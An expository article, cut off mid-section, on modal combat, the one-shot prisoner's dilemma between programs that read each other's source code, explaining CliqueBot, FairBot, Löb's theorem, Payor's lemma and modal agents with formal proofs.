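# Modal combat: the one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's source code

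## The game, the exchange of source code and the logic of proof

Modal combat is a version of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma played by computer programs. Each program reads the other's source code and chooses whether to cooperate or defect based on what it can prove about the other's behaviour. The name comes from modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" to ordinary statements; the operator here means "provably". The subject took its present form at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) showed that two programs can cooperate in a single play of the game without being copies of each other and without letting programs that defect exploit them.

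In the 1980s, before that result, economists and computer scientists began studying games between programs that read each other's source code. They found a simpler way for such programs to cooperate, but it works only between exact copies.

### The dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). They choose at the same time and play once. The payoffs below come from Howard (1988), *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

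| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gains a point by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

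Howard lists two more arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player would gain by being the only one to change. Defection also guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while cooperation may bring 0. Playing the game a fixed number of times does not help, since the players have reason to defect in the last round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

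This reasoning assumes that Column's action stays the same whichever action Row picks. The assumption is fair when the players know nothing about each other, because Column then has nothing to react to. It fails once Column's action can depend on how Row decides.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

In the changed game, two programmers write programs A and B and submit them, neither knowing what the other has written. Each program takes source code as input and returns C or D. A referee runs A on the code of B and B on the code of A. In the notation of *Loebian cooperation version 2*, an online draft on the subject, A(B) is the action that A returns when its input is B. If A(B) = C and B(A) = D, the outcome is (C, D), so the first programmer gets 0 and the second gets 3.

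The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C, and DefectBot always returns D. Other programs can be as complex as the programmer likes, but they must return an answer. Howard ensures this by limiting running time. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) uses a programming language without loops, so every program stops, and it heavily penalizes submitting a faulty program.

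Howard credits the idea to the economist Ken Binmore, who proposed studying games between players who have the code numbers of their programs written on their foreheads. But Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore's analysis rejects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

Tennenholtz called a stable outcome of the new game a program equilibrium. It is a pair of submitted programs such that neither programmer would do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. The dominance argument no longer applies, because a programmer who replaces a cooperating program with DefectBot changes the text that the opponent reads, and so may change what the opponent does.

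### CliqueBot

A program can make cooperation stable by comparing the opponent's source code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. Howard called this program MIRROR. Just before going to press, he learned that Preston McAfee had independently come up with it in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz built the theory of program equilibrium around it, and Barasz and colleagues gave it its current name, CliqueBot.

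CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself, so if both programmers submit it, each gets 2. If one programmer switches to a program with different text, CliqueBot defects against it. That programmer then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. The pair (CliqueBot, CliqueBot) is therefore a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation.

| | CliqueBot | DefectBot |
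|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If these two programs are the only choices, submitting CliqueBot never scores less than submitting DefectBot and sometimes scores a point more. Howard imagines a tournament with five copies of each, in which every player meets every other once. Each DefectBot scores 1 point against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot scores 2 points against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

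The table also shows that a pair of DefectBots is an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. Tennenholtz proved that there are many more equilibria, so exchanging code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A program can carry out an agreed plan when it meets a copy of itself, and respond to any other text with the action that hurts the opponent most. Programs can therefore sustain any combination of independent, possibly randomised, choices that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves against an opponent trying to minimise that player's payoff, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, if Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three times in four, Row gets 1.5 on average and Column gets 2.25. Both get more than 1, so this plan is a program equilibrium even though it favours Column.

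CliqueBot needs to hold its own source code, but it can't store its whole text as a quotation, because the quotation would have to contain itself, and so on without end. Howard's solution is to store half of the text and use it twice. The first half of the algorithm is a set of instructions, and the second half is the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in quotation marks. Only a text with exactly this form passes, and the algorithm itself has this form.

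Howard also gives the algorithm as a 37-line BASIC program, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen data lines that repeat those instructions as text, and an end line. A loop goes through the stored text twice. The first pass compares the text with the opponent's instructions, and the second puts the word DATA in front and compares the result with the opponent's data lines.

Programmers call this technique quining, after the quine, a program that prints its own text. The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, guarantees that whatever a programmer wants a program to do with its own source code, some program does it. McAfee's version of CliqueBot used this theorem, according to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Tennenholtz's programming language makes quining unnecessary because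 it has names for both players' files, P1 and P2. In that language, CliqueBot cooperates if P1 = P2 and otherwise defects.

Barasz and colleagues call a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. An unexploitable program never gets the payoff of 0, but the property doesn't otherwise determine how much it earns. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its exact copy, which cooperates back. DefectBot is also unexploitable, since it never cooperates. CooperateBot is exploitable because DefectBot gets 3 points against it.

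CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares texts. If a programmer adds a comment, a line the computer skips, to one copy, that copy still carries out the same steps as the original, but the texts no longer match. Each program therefore defects against the other, and both programmers get 1. Howard observed that a few extra spaces have the same effect, if the programmer changes the corresponding data line to match. The result is a population of nearly identical types that cooperate within a type and defect across types, which Howard remarks is "scarcely unknown in the real world". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "extremely fragile". They have in mind the fairly likely case of two communities that each write a slightly different CliqueBot. To cooperate, the programmers must agree on one exact text beforehand,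 and it is hard to see how strangers would do that.

Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. This also answers the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, with no game between them, because the programs can now be different individuals that share one routine. A programmer might instead give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, including only programs that cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues grant that this helps a little, but the programmer still has to do all the thinking in advance, and CliqueBot defects against any opponent missing from the list, however cooperative it is. A better program would work out for itself what the opponent will do.

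### Why running the opponent's code fails

The obvious way for a program A to predict its opponent B is to run B on the input A. A then returns the same action as B. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot. But if B has the same design as A, then A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again, and so on, and no copy ever returns an action.

A time limit stops the regress but does not produce cooperation. Howard considers a program that simulates its opponent for up to N steps, then plays the action the simulation predicts, or defects if the simulation has not finished. Two copies of this program defect against each other. Simulating a program to its end takes more steps than running it, and both copies run for the same number of steps, so neither can finish simulating the other within N steps. A program with a much larger N can predict those with a smaller N, but not those with the same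 N, and there is always some program with a larger N. Letting each program stop simulating at random works better.

More computing power would not remove the problem behind the regress. For example, if one program always does what its opponent does and the other always does the reverse, no pair of actions fits both programs. If the first cooperates, the second must defect, so the first must defect too, which makes the second cooperate. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) makes the point with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices agree and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs playing this game cannot both predict each other correctly and both act on the prediction. The paper also quotes Binmore's point that a general-purpose computer can predict the other machine perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

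If two programs each copy the other's move, (C, C) and (D, D) are both consistent outcomes, but the programs reach neither by simulating each other. If each program instead searches for a proof that the other cooperates, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both cooperate.

The programs receive each other's source code because it contains everything needed to predict a deterministic program. Real players usually have partial information about one another, and LaVictoire and colleagues treat full access to code as the limiting case. Instead of simulating its opponent, a program can search for a proof, which is a finite argument about what the opponent's code must do. If it finds one, it does not need to run the opponent.

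### Proofs about programs

A formal theory has a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for drawing conclusions. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check such a list line by line without interpreting the sentences. It can also search for proofs by checking every possible text in order of length.

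Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction. "PA proves φ" means that some proof in PA ends with the sentence φ.

PA has no words for programs or proofs, only for numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to turn texts into numbers. In the scheme in Sider's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, each symbol has its own number: 0 has 1, the equals sign has 5, and so on. The code for a string of symbols is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, in order, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The sentence "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the sentence from 2430. The same method works for proofs, which are lists of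 sentences, and for source code.

Statements about what a program does then become statements about numbers. For any opponent X, the statement that DefectBot defects against X, written [DB(X) = D], translates into arithmetic, and PA proves it. The proof is short because DefectBot's only instruction is to return D. It also covers every X at once, whereas running DefectBot would test one opponent at a time.

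Proofs are also texts with code numbers, so PA can express statements about them too. "Some number is the code of a PA proof of φ" is a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □φ. This is what "provably" means in modal combat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that the meaning of □ is not in dispute, which is an advantage over most modal operators, such as necessity and knowledge.

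"PA proves φ" and "□φ" are easy to confuse. The first is a statement about PA, made from outside it. The second is a sentence in PA's own language, so it can appear as a line in a proof, and one can ask whether PA proves it. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ. For example, PA proves [DB(X) = D]. That proof has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that the number codes a correct proof, so PA also proves □[DB(X) = D]. When φ has no proof, PA cannot confirm this in the same way, because it would have to check infinitely many numbers to rule out every possible code.

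A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A program that acts on a proof relies on soundness. If PA is sound and proves that the opponent will cooperate, the opponent will cooperate. Mathematicians have little doubt that PA is sound. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound, and the theorem that explains why also applies to what programs can prove about each other.

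### What PA cannot prove

Gödel proved two theorems in 1931 about theories of this kind. By the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. By the second, such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The consistency of PA is then the sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no PA proof of a contradiction", and if PA is consistent it does not prove this sentence. (This is also why a consistent theory may be unsound. Add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and no contradiction results, though the new theory proves something untrue.)

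DefectBot always defects, so if PA is sound, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and the sentence ¬□[DB(X) = C] is true. PA does not prove this sentence, even though it seems obvious.

PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would give a contradiction. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that □[DB(X) = C] implies □⊥. PA also proves that □⊥ implies □[DB(X) = C], because every sentence follows from a contradiction. The two sentences are therefore equivalent in PA, and so are their negations, "no PA proof shows that DefectBot cooperates" and "PA is consistent". A PA proof of the first negation would give a PA proof of the second, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

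The second step works for any sentence φ in place of [DB(X) = C]. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that φ has no PA proof.

We can add the missing statement, ¬□⊥, to PA as an axiom. The resulting system is called PA+1. Anyone who accepts that PA is sound has good reason to accept PA+1, since the added axiom is then true. In PA+1, the first step above directly implies that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Even in PA+1, □φ still means that φ is provable in PA.

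| Statement | PA | PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot defects against X | proves it | proves it |
| PA has a proof that DefectBot defects against X | proves it | proves it |
| PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates with X | does not prove it | proves it |

Gödel's theorem also applies to PA+1, so PA+1 does not prove its own consistency. PA+2 adds the statement that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the statement that PA+2 is consistent, and so on indefinitely.

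The difference between the levels becomes important when an opponent's action, unlike DefectBot's, depends on whether a proof exists. A program that searches all PA proofs without limit may never finish, so Barasz and colleagues replace such programs with formulas of arithmetic that have a blank for the opponent's code number. The result is cooperation if the completed formula is true and defection if it is false. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the same idealisation as a program that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists.

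A program's action depends on which sentences are true, but its opponents can find out only what they can prove about it. FairBot, for instance, cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. It defects against DefectBot because there is no such proof. A third program could not prove this defection in PA and would need PA+1 to do so.

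## Settling a match by proof

FairBot is the simplest program that acts on a proof. With X for the opponent's source code, its instructions are:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves [X(FairBot) = C]:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Logicians write the same definition as FB(X) ↔ □X(FB), where FB(X) means "FairBot cooperates with X", X(FB) means "X cooperates with FairBot", and ↔ means "if and only if".

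FairBot's definition refers to FairBot itself. A program can do this by quining, as CliqueBot does. Formulas of arithmetic can do it because of the diagonal lemma: for any property of code numbers that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. The proof of Löb's theorem below also uses this lemma.

PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too and both programmers get 2. FairBot and DefectBot defect against each other, and both programmers get 1. CliqueBot also defects against FairBot, because FairBot's text differs from its own, and FairBot defects as well.

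FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that PA proves nothing false about what these programs return.

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot but could have got 3 by defecting. A later program, PrudentBot, avoids this loss.

### Two FairBots

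If both programmers submit FairBot, each program cooperates only if PA proves that the other cooperates. This looks like the regress that makes simulation fail, in which each program waits for a result about the other.

The definitions alone allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, each search succeeds and both cooperate. If PA cannot prove that either one cooperates, each search fails and both defect. One program cannot cooperate while the other defects, because FairBot is unexploitable. The same two outcomes were possible for a pair of programs that copy each other's move, and nothing determined which would occur.

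When FairBot plays its own copy, the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is true if and only if PA proves it. Logicians call a sentence that asserts its own provability a Henkin sentence. It resembles "this sentence is true", which can be either true or false without contradiction, but whether PA has a proof is a definite mathematical fact. Martin Löb showed in the 1950s that PA proves Henkin sentences.

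### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that PA proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ, which means "if φ is provable, then φ".

Anyone who trusts PA believes "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA itself proves this implication only when it also proves φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction, ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction.

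The proof uses three properties of the box.

- *Necessitation.* If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- *Distributivity.* PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of "if φ, then ψ" followed by a proof of φ needs only one more line to become a proof of ψ.
- *Internal necessitation.* PA proves □φ → □□φ. PA can itself carry out the reasoning behind necessitation.

It also uses a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then φ". By the diagonal lemma, there is such a sentence for which PA proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ). If PA proves □φ → φ, then it also proves each of the following lines.

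| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ → (□Ψ → φ) | definition of Ψ |
| 2 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → φ)) | necessitation, line 1 |
| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ) | distributivity, line 2 |
| 4 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ) | distributivity, line 3 |
| 5 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | internal necessitation |
| 6 | □Ψ → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 8 | □Ψ → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | Ψ | line 8 and the definition of Ψ |
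| 10 | □Ψ | necessitation, line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 show that if PA proves Ψ, it also proves φ. A proof of Ψ lets PA prove that Ψ is provable, and Ψ is the statement that if Ψ is provable, φ holds. These lines work for any φ, true or false. Line 7 uses the assumption to replace "φ is provable" with φ. Line 8 is then the statement that if Ψ is provable, φ holds, which is Ψ itself. PA has therefore proved Ψ, and φ follows.

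### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let φ be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is programmed to cooperate if it finds a proof of φ. This fact about its code is provable in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. Each copy's search therefore succeeds, and the outcome is (C, C).

For FairBot, "if φ is provable, then φ" is true because the programmer wrote the program to make φ true when it finds a proof of φ. For most other sentences, the implication expresses confidence that what PA proves is true, which PA can't prove in general.

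This short proof relies on the two programs being identical, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident", so they give a longer proof for two separately written versions, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and let B be "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". FB₂ cooperates if PA proves A, and FB₁ cooperates if PA proves B. In the table, ∧ means "and".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
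|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | the code of the two programs |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of both gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, line 4 |

Barasz and colleagues call the pattern in line 1 a Löbian circle. There is a finite proof that both programs will cooperate, so a program that checks every possible proof in order of length will eventually reach a proof that the other cooperates. It then stops and cooperates. Neither program has to predict the other's search step by step.

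The proof uses only the half of FairBot's definition that says to cooperate if there is a proof. So FairBot cooperates with any program for which PA can verify the same half, whatever else that program does. The other half, which says to defect if there is no proof, makes FairBot unexploitable.

Vladimir Slepnev proved the result first, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the proof with his permission. In a summary for the discussion forum LessWrong, they trace the algorithm to a 2010 post there by Slepnev, under the name cousin_it. That version searched proofs up to some large fixed length. Levine calls the theorem "deeply surprising", since asking whether a proof of cooperation could exist does not seem to help in building one. There is little room to doubt the theorem, however, as Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of cooperation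 in the proof checker Lean 4, along with an automated procedure that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

### The default action

The preference for cooperation must come from the programs, because Löb's theorem is not about cooperation. Barasz and colleagues attribute it to what they call the positive criterion for action. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise.

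Reversing FairBot's default changes the outcome. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, even though cooperating by default sounds more generous than FairBot's approach. Let A be "the first program defects" and B be "the second program defects". Each program defects if PA proves that the other does, so PA again proves □A → B and □B → A. The five lines above apply unchanged, so PA proves that both programs defect.

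| | FairBot | Reversed program |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a proof that the opponent | cooperates | defects |
| If it finds one | C | D |
| If there is none | D | C |
| Against CooperateBot | C | C |
| Against DefectBot | D | D |
| Against its own copy | C | D |

FairBot and the reversed program make the same moves against CooperateBot and DefectBot. When each plays its own copy, FairBot earns 2 for its programmer and the reversed program earns 1.

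The reversed program is also exploitable, for example by FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the reversed program cooperates. But the reversed program cooperates exactly when PA has no proof that FairBot defects, and if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence has no proof in PA. So FairBot finds no proof and defects. PA can't prove that FairBot defects either, because FairBot defects exactly when PA has no proof that the reversed program cooperates. The reversed program therefore finds no proof and cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and the reversed program gets 0.

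A programmer who wants cooperation should therefore make cooperation the action that requires a proof. Two programs of the same kind reach a better outcome this way, even though demanding evidence before cooperating seems the more suspicious policy.

### What the two programs must share

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different schemes for turning sentences into numbers. CliqueBot would defect in both cases. The proof of cooperation depends only on line 1 of the circle, which PA can verify for any program that carries out FairBot's instructions.

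The two programs can even use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues give a sufficient condition: Löb's theorem holds in some common system, each program's own system proves everything the common system proves, and the common system can verify these facts about the two programs.

Suppose PA is the common system, FB₁ searches for proofs in a theory T₁, and FB₂ searches in a theory T₂, where both theories extend PA. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, then T₁ and T₂ prove it too, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. PA proves this implication, which is line 4 of the circle, with the box still meaning "provable in PA". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, and so they do. The argument doesn't use the axioms that T₁ and T₂ add to PA.

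Those extra axioms can even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1 and another uses PA with the opposite axiom, that PA is inconsistent, and the two still cooperate.

FairBots that rely on different theories are not equally safe, though. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects, because PA is consistent. But a theory with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that this opponent cooperates, so a FairBot that relies on that theory cooperates and gets 0. FairBots need only share a core of arithmetic to cooperate with each other, but each one is protected from exploitation only if its own theory is right about its opponents.

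### Payor's lemma

Löb's proof needs the sentence Ψ, which has nothing to do with the game. Payor's lemma, a result by James Payor, can be proved without Ψ. It states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) gives a six-line proof.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | true whatever x says |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distributivity, line 1 |
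| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

One could apply Löb's theorem at line 4, but the assumption in line 3 is stronger than the one in Löb's theorem and is enough to finish the proof. The argument doesn't use internal necessitation either. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* observes, the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic (one with necessitation and distributivity), while Löb's theorem holds only in some.

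The formula is easier to read if x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x as the group verifying that it will cooperate, and □x → x as the group being trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. On this reading, the lemma means that if verified trustworthiness is enough to make everyone cooperate, everyone cooperates. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, puts the contrast in similar terms. By Löb's theorem, trusting a belief is enough for having it, whereas Payor's lemma requires a proof that the trust makes the belief come true.

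In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited proof searches. He later applied Payor's lemma to groups of programs. For a group of three, let E be the statement "all three cooperate". Each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E, the statement that if E is provable, then E is true. If all three use PA, together they satisfy □(□E → E) → E, so by Payor's lemma all three cooperate. The programs may also use different extensions of PA, in which case □ means "provable in all three systems".

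Critch claims that this approach avoids the auxiliary sentence Ψ, because the statement about cooperation already has the self-supporting form that the proof needs. Critch also claims that it is shorter, at about six lines of logic compared with about eighteen for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem. It does save lines for a reader who starts from the basic properties of the box, but a reader who already accepts Löb's theorem needs only the five lines of the Löbian circle.

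### The "Payorian FairBot"

In March 2026 the LessWrong post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applied Critch's idea to a match between two programs. It defines "Payorian FairBot" by x ↔ □(□x → y), where x means "this program cooperates" and y means "its opponent cooperates". The program cooperates if and only if PA proves that, if PA proves the program cooperates, then its opponent cooperates.

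The program defects against DefectBot, as it should, because PA, if consistent, cannot prove that there is no proof of x. An "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so if PA could prove that there is no proof of x, □x → y would be provable for any opponent, and the program would cooperate even with DefectBot. Readers raised this worry in the comments on Critch's post.

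Now let the opponent be of the same kind, so that y ↔ □(□y → x). The proof of cooperation takes four lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □x → □(□y → x) | if x holds, so does "if □y, then x" |
| 2 | □x → y | line 1 and the opponent's definition |
| 3 | □(□x → y) | necessitation, line 2 |
| 4 | x | line 3 and the program's own definition |

Swapping the programs' roles gives y. The post makes the argument with Kripke frames, diagrams of linked possible worlds in which one evaluates formulas instead of deriving them. It assumes that the program defects and finds a contradiction two worlds down. The first world down is like the program imagining its opponent, and the second is like that imagined opponent imagining the program. For the original FairBot, the same method had taken the post's author four worlds down and required the sentence Ψ. The post concludes that Payor's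 version is simpler and closer to how people think about one another. On 1 July 2026, the same author's *How to read tableaux* still treated the two FairBots as different programs, one with a simple mechanism and one without.

Later that month the author published a correction titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. A comment under Critch's post sketches the short proof that the two are equivalent.

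- Suppose □y, so that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Then PA also proves the weaker statement □x → y, and by definition the program cooperates. So □y implies x.
- Suppose x. By definition, x is equivalent to a statement that something is provable, and internal necessitation makes any such statement provable if it is true. So x implies □x, and by internal necessitation again □□x. The definition also gives □(□x → y), from which distributivity yields □□x → □y. So x implies □y.

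Together these give x ↔ □y, which is FairBot's definition. The two programs therefore take the same action in every match, and the difference between two worlds and four is only in the proofs. Payor's condition does not produce a new kind of player, though it is useful to know that a proof of cooperation can be so short.

This approach does not avoid Löb's theorem entirely, either. The steps above derive FairBot's condition from Payor's without the theorem, but the converse requires it. A program that already has FairBot's definition satisfies x ↔ □y. Showing that it also satisfies Payor's condition requires deriving □y from □(□□y → y), and the three properties of the box are not enough for that. The programmer avoids Löb's theorem by choosing a condition that has the self-supporting structure built in. Payor later added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*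 (2023) saying that the constructions may be closer to using Löb's theorem than he first thought.

Other definitions are also equivalent to FairBot's. *Is there only one FairBot* shows this for the condition in Slepnev's 2010 post and for Payor's by substituting □y for x and checking that the result is a theorem of GL, the modal logic in which □ means "provable". The condition x ↔ □(x ↔ y), "cooperate if and only if PA proves that both programs act alike", passes the same test.

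The post asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable program that cooperates with itself and consults only its opponent's action towards it. A reply gives a counterexample, x ↔ □□y, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable if PA is sound, and by Löb's theorem it cooperates with a copy of itself. But PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against this program, because proving that the program defects against DefectBot takes a stronger theory than the one PrudentBot uses.

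## Settling a match by calculation

Each match so far has needed its own argument, such as Löb's theorem for two FairBots or the consistency of PA for FairBot against the reversed program. Finding a proof takes ingenuity, and failing to find one does not show that none exists. For a large class of programs, however, a routine method works. One writes each program as a formula of GL, combines the formulas into a system of equations, and fills in a table level by level until the values stop changing. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares this to using a truth table in ordinary logic instead of writing out a proof.

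### Programs as formulas

The formulas of GL contain letters that stand for statements, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (a contradiction), the usual connectives, and the box. Here x means "this program cooperates" and y means "its opponent cooperates with it", so ¬x means that the program defects and ¬y means that its opponent defects.

| Program | Formula |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | x ↔ ⊤ |
| DefectBot | x ↔ ⊥ |
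| FairBot | x ↔ □y |
| Reversed program | x ↔ ¬□¬y |

The last line is the program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

Some programs' moves also depend on how the opponent treats a third program. PrudentBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The box means "provable in PA", so the second condition must be restated in terms of PA. PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that PA's consistency implies the statement. If d means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", PrudentBot's formula is therefore x ↔ □y ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d).

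*Modal combat*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, notes that GL can't express "for every program" or "for some program". A formula can mention DefectBot and other named programs, but it can't state that the opponent cooperates with at least one program.

### Why actions must be inside boxes

If formulas could refer directly to the opponent's action, a problem described earlier would return. A program that copies its opponent (x ↔ y) has no consistent outcome against one that does the reverse (y ↔ ¬x), and two copiers have two consistent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

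Barasz and colleagues point out the same difficulty in an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge. There, strategies respond to each other's outputs, and the outcome is any combination of actions consistent with every strategy. Many interesting cases have several such combinations or none, so the proposal does not give an algorithm.

The solution is to let a program's action depend only on what PA can prove about actions. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, calls a formula *modalized* in a letter if every occurrence of that letter is inside a box, and *fully modalized* if this holds for all its letters. The formulas □y and ¬□¬y are fully modalized, as are PrudentBot's formula and the letterless formulas ⊤ and ⊥. The formula y ∧ □y is not, because its first y is outside the box.

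Putting the actions inside boxes turns the copier into FairBot, x ↔ □y. Its opponent becomes a program, here called the contrary program, that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates, y ↔ ¬□x. The two equations no longer contradict each other, because a program can cooperate even if PA can't prove that it does. The calculation below shows that FairBot defects and the contrary program cooperates.

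### Modal agents and rank

Barasz and colleagues define a *modal agent* as follows. A program X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank less than k, and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Here X(Z) means "X cooperates with Z". So a modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about how the opponent acts towards the agent and towards a fixed list of simpler reference programs.

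An agent of rank 0 has no reference programs. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, the reversed program and the contrary program all have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions how the opponent acts towards DefectBot. A program that tested its opponent against PrudentBot would have rank 2.

Each reference program must have a lower rank than the program that refers to it, so the chain of references ends at rank 0. Barasz and colleagues compare this rule to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which avoids paradoxes by sorting objects into levels.

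A program's rank depends on the third programs it consults, not on how deeply its boxes are nested. The program x ↔ □□y has two nested boxes but rank 0, because it consults no third program. *Modal combat* defines rank in terms of these reference programs but later also uses "rank" to mean the number of nested boxes.

A modal agent's formula may also mention the agent's own action, but only inside a box. Barasz and colleagues proved that every such formula is equivalent to one without the self-reference. For example, Payor's condition, x ↔ □(□x → y), is equivalent to FairBot's, x ↔ □y.

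### One outcome for each match

When two modal agents of rank 0 play each other, their formulas form a system of two equations. FairBot against the reversed program gives x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□¬x. Substituting the second into the first gives x ↔ □¬□¬x, which has x on both sides.

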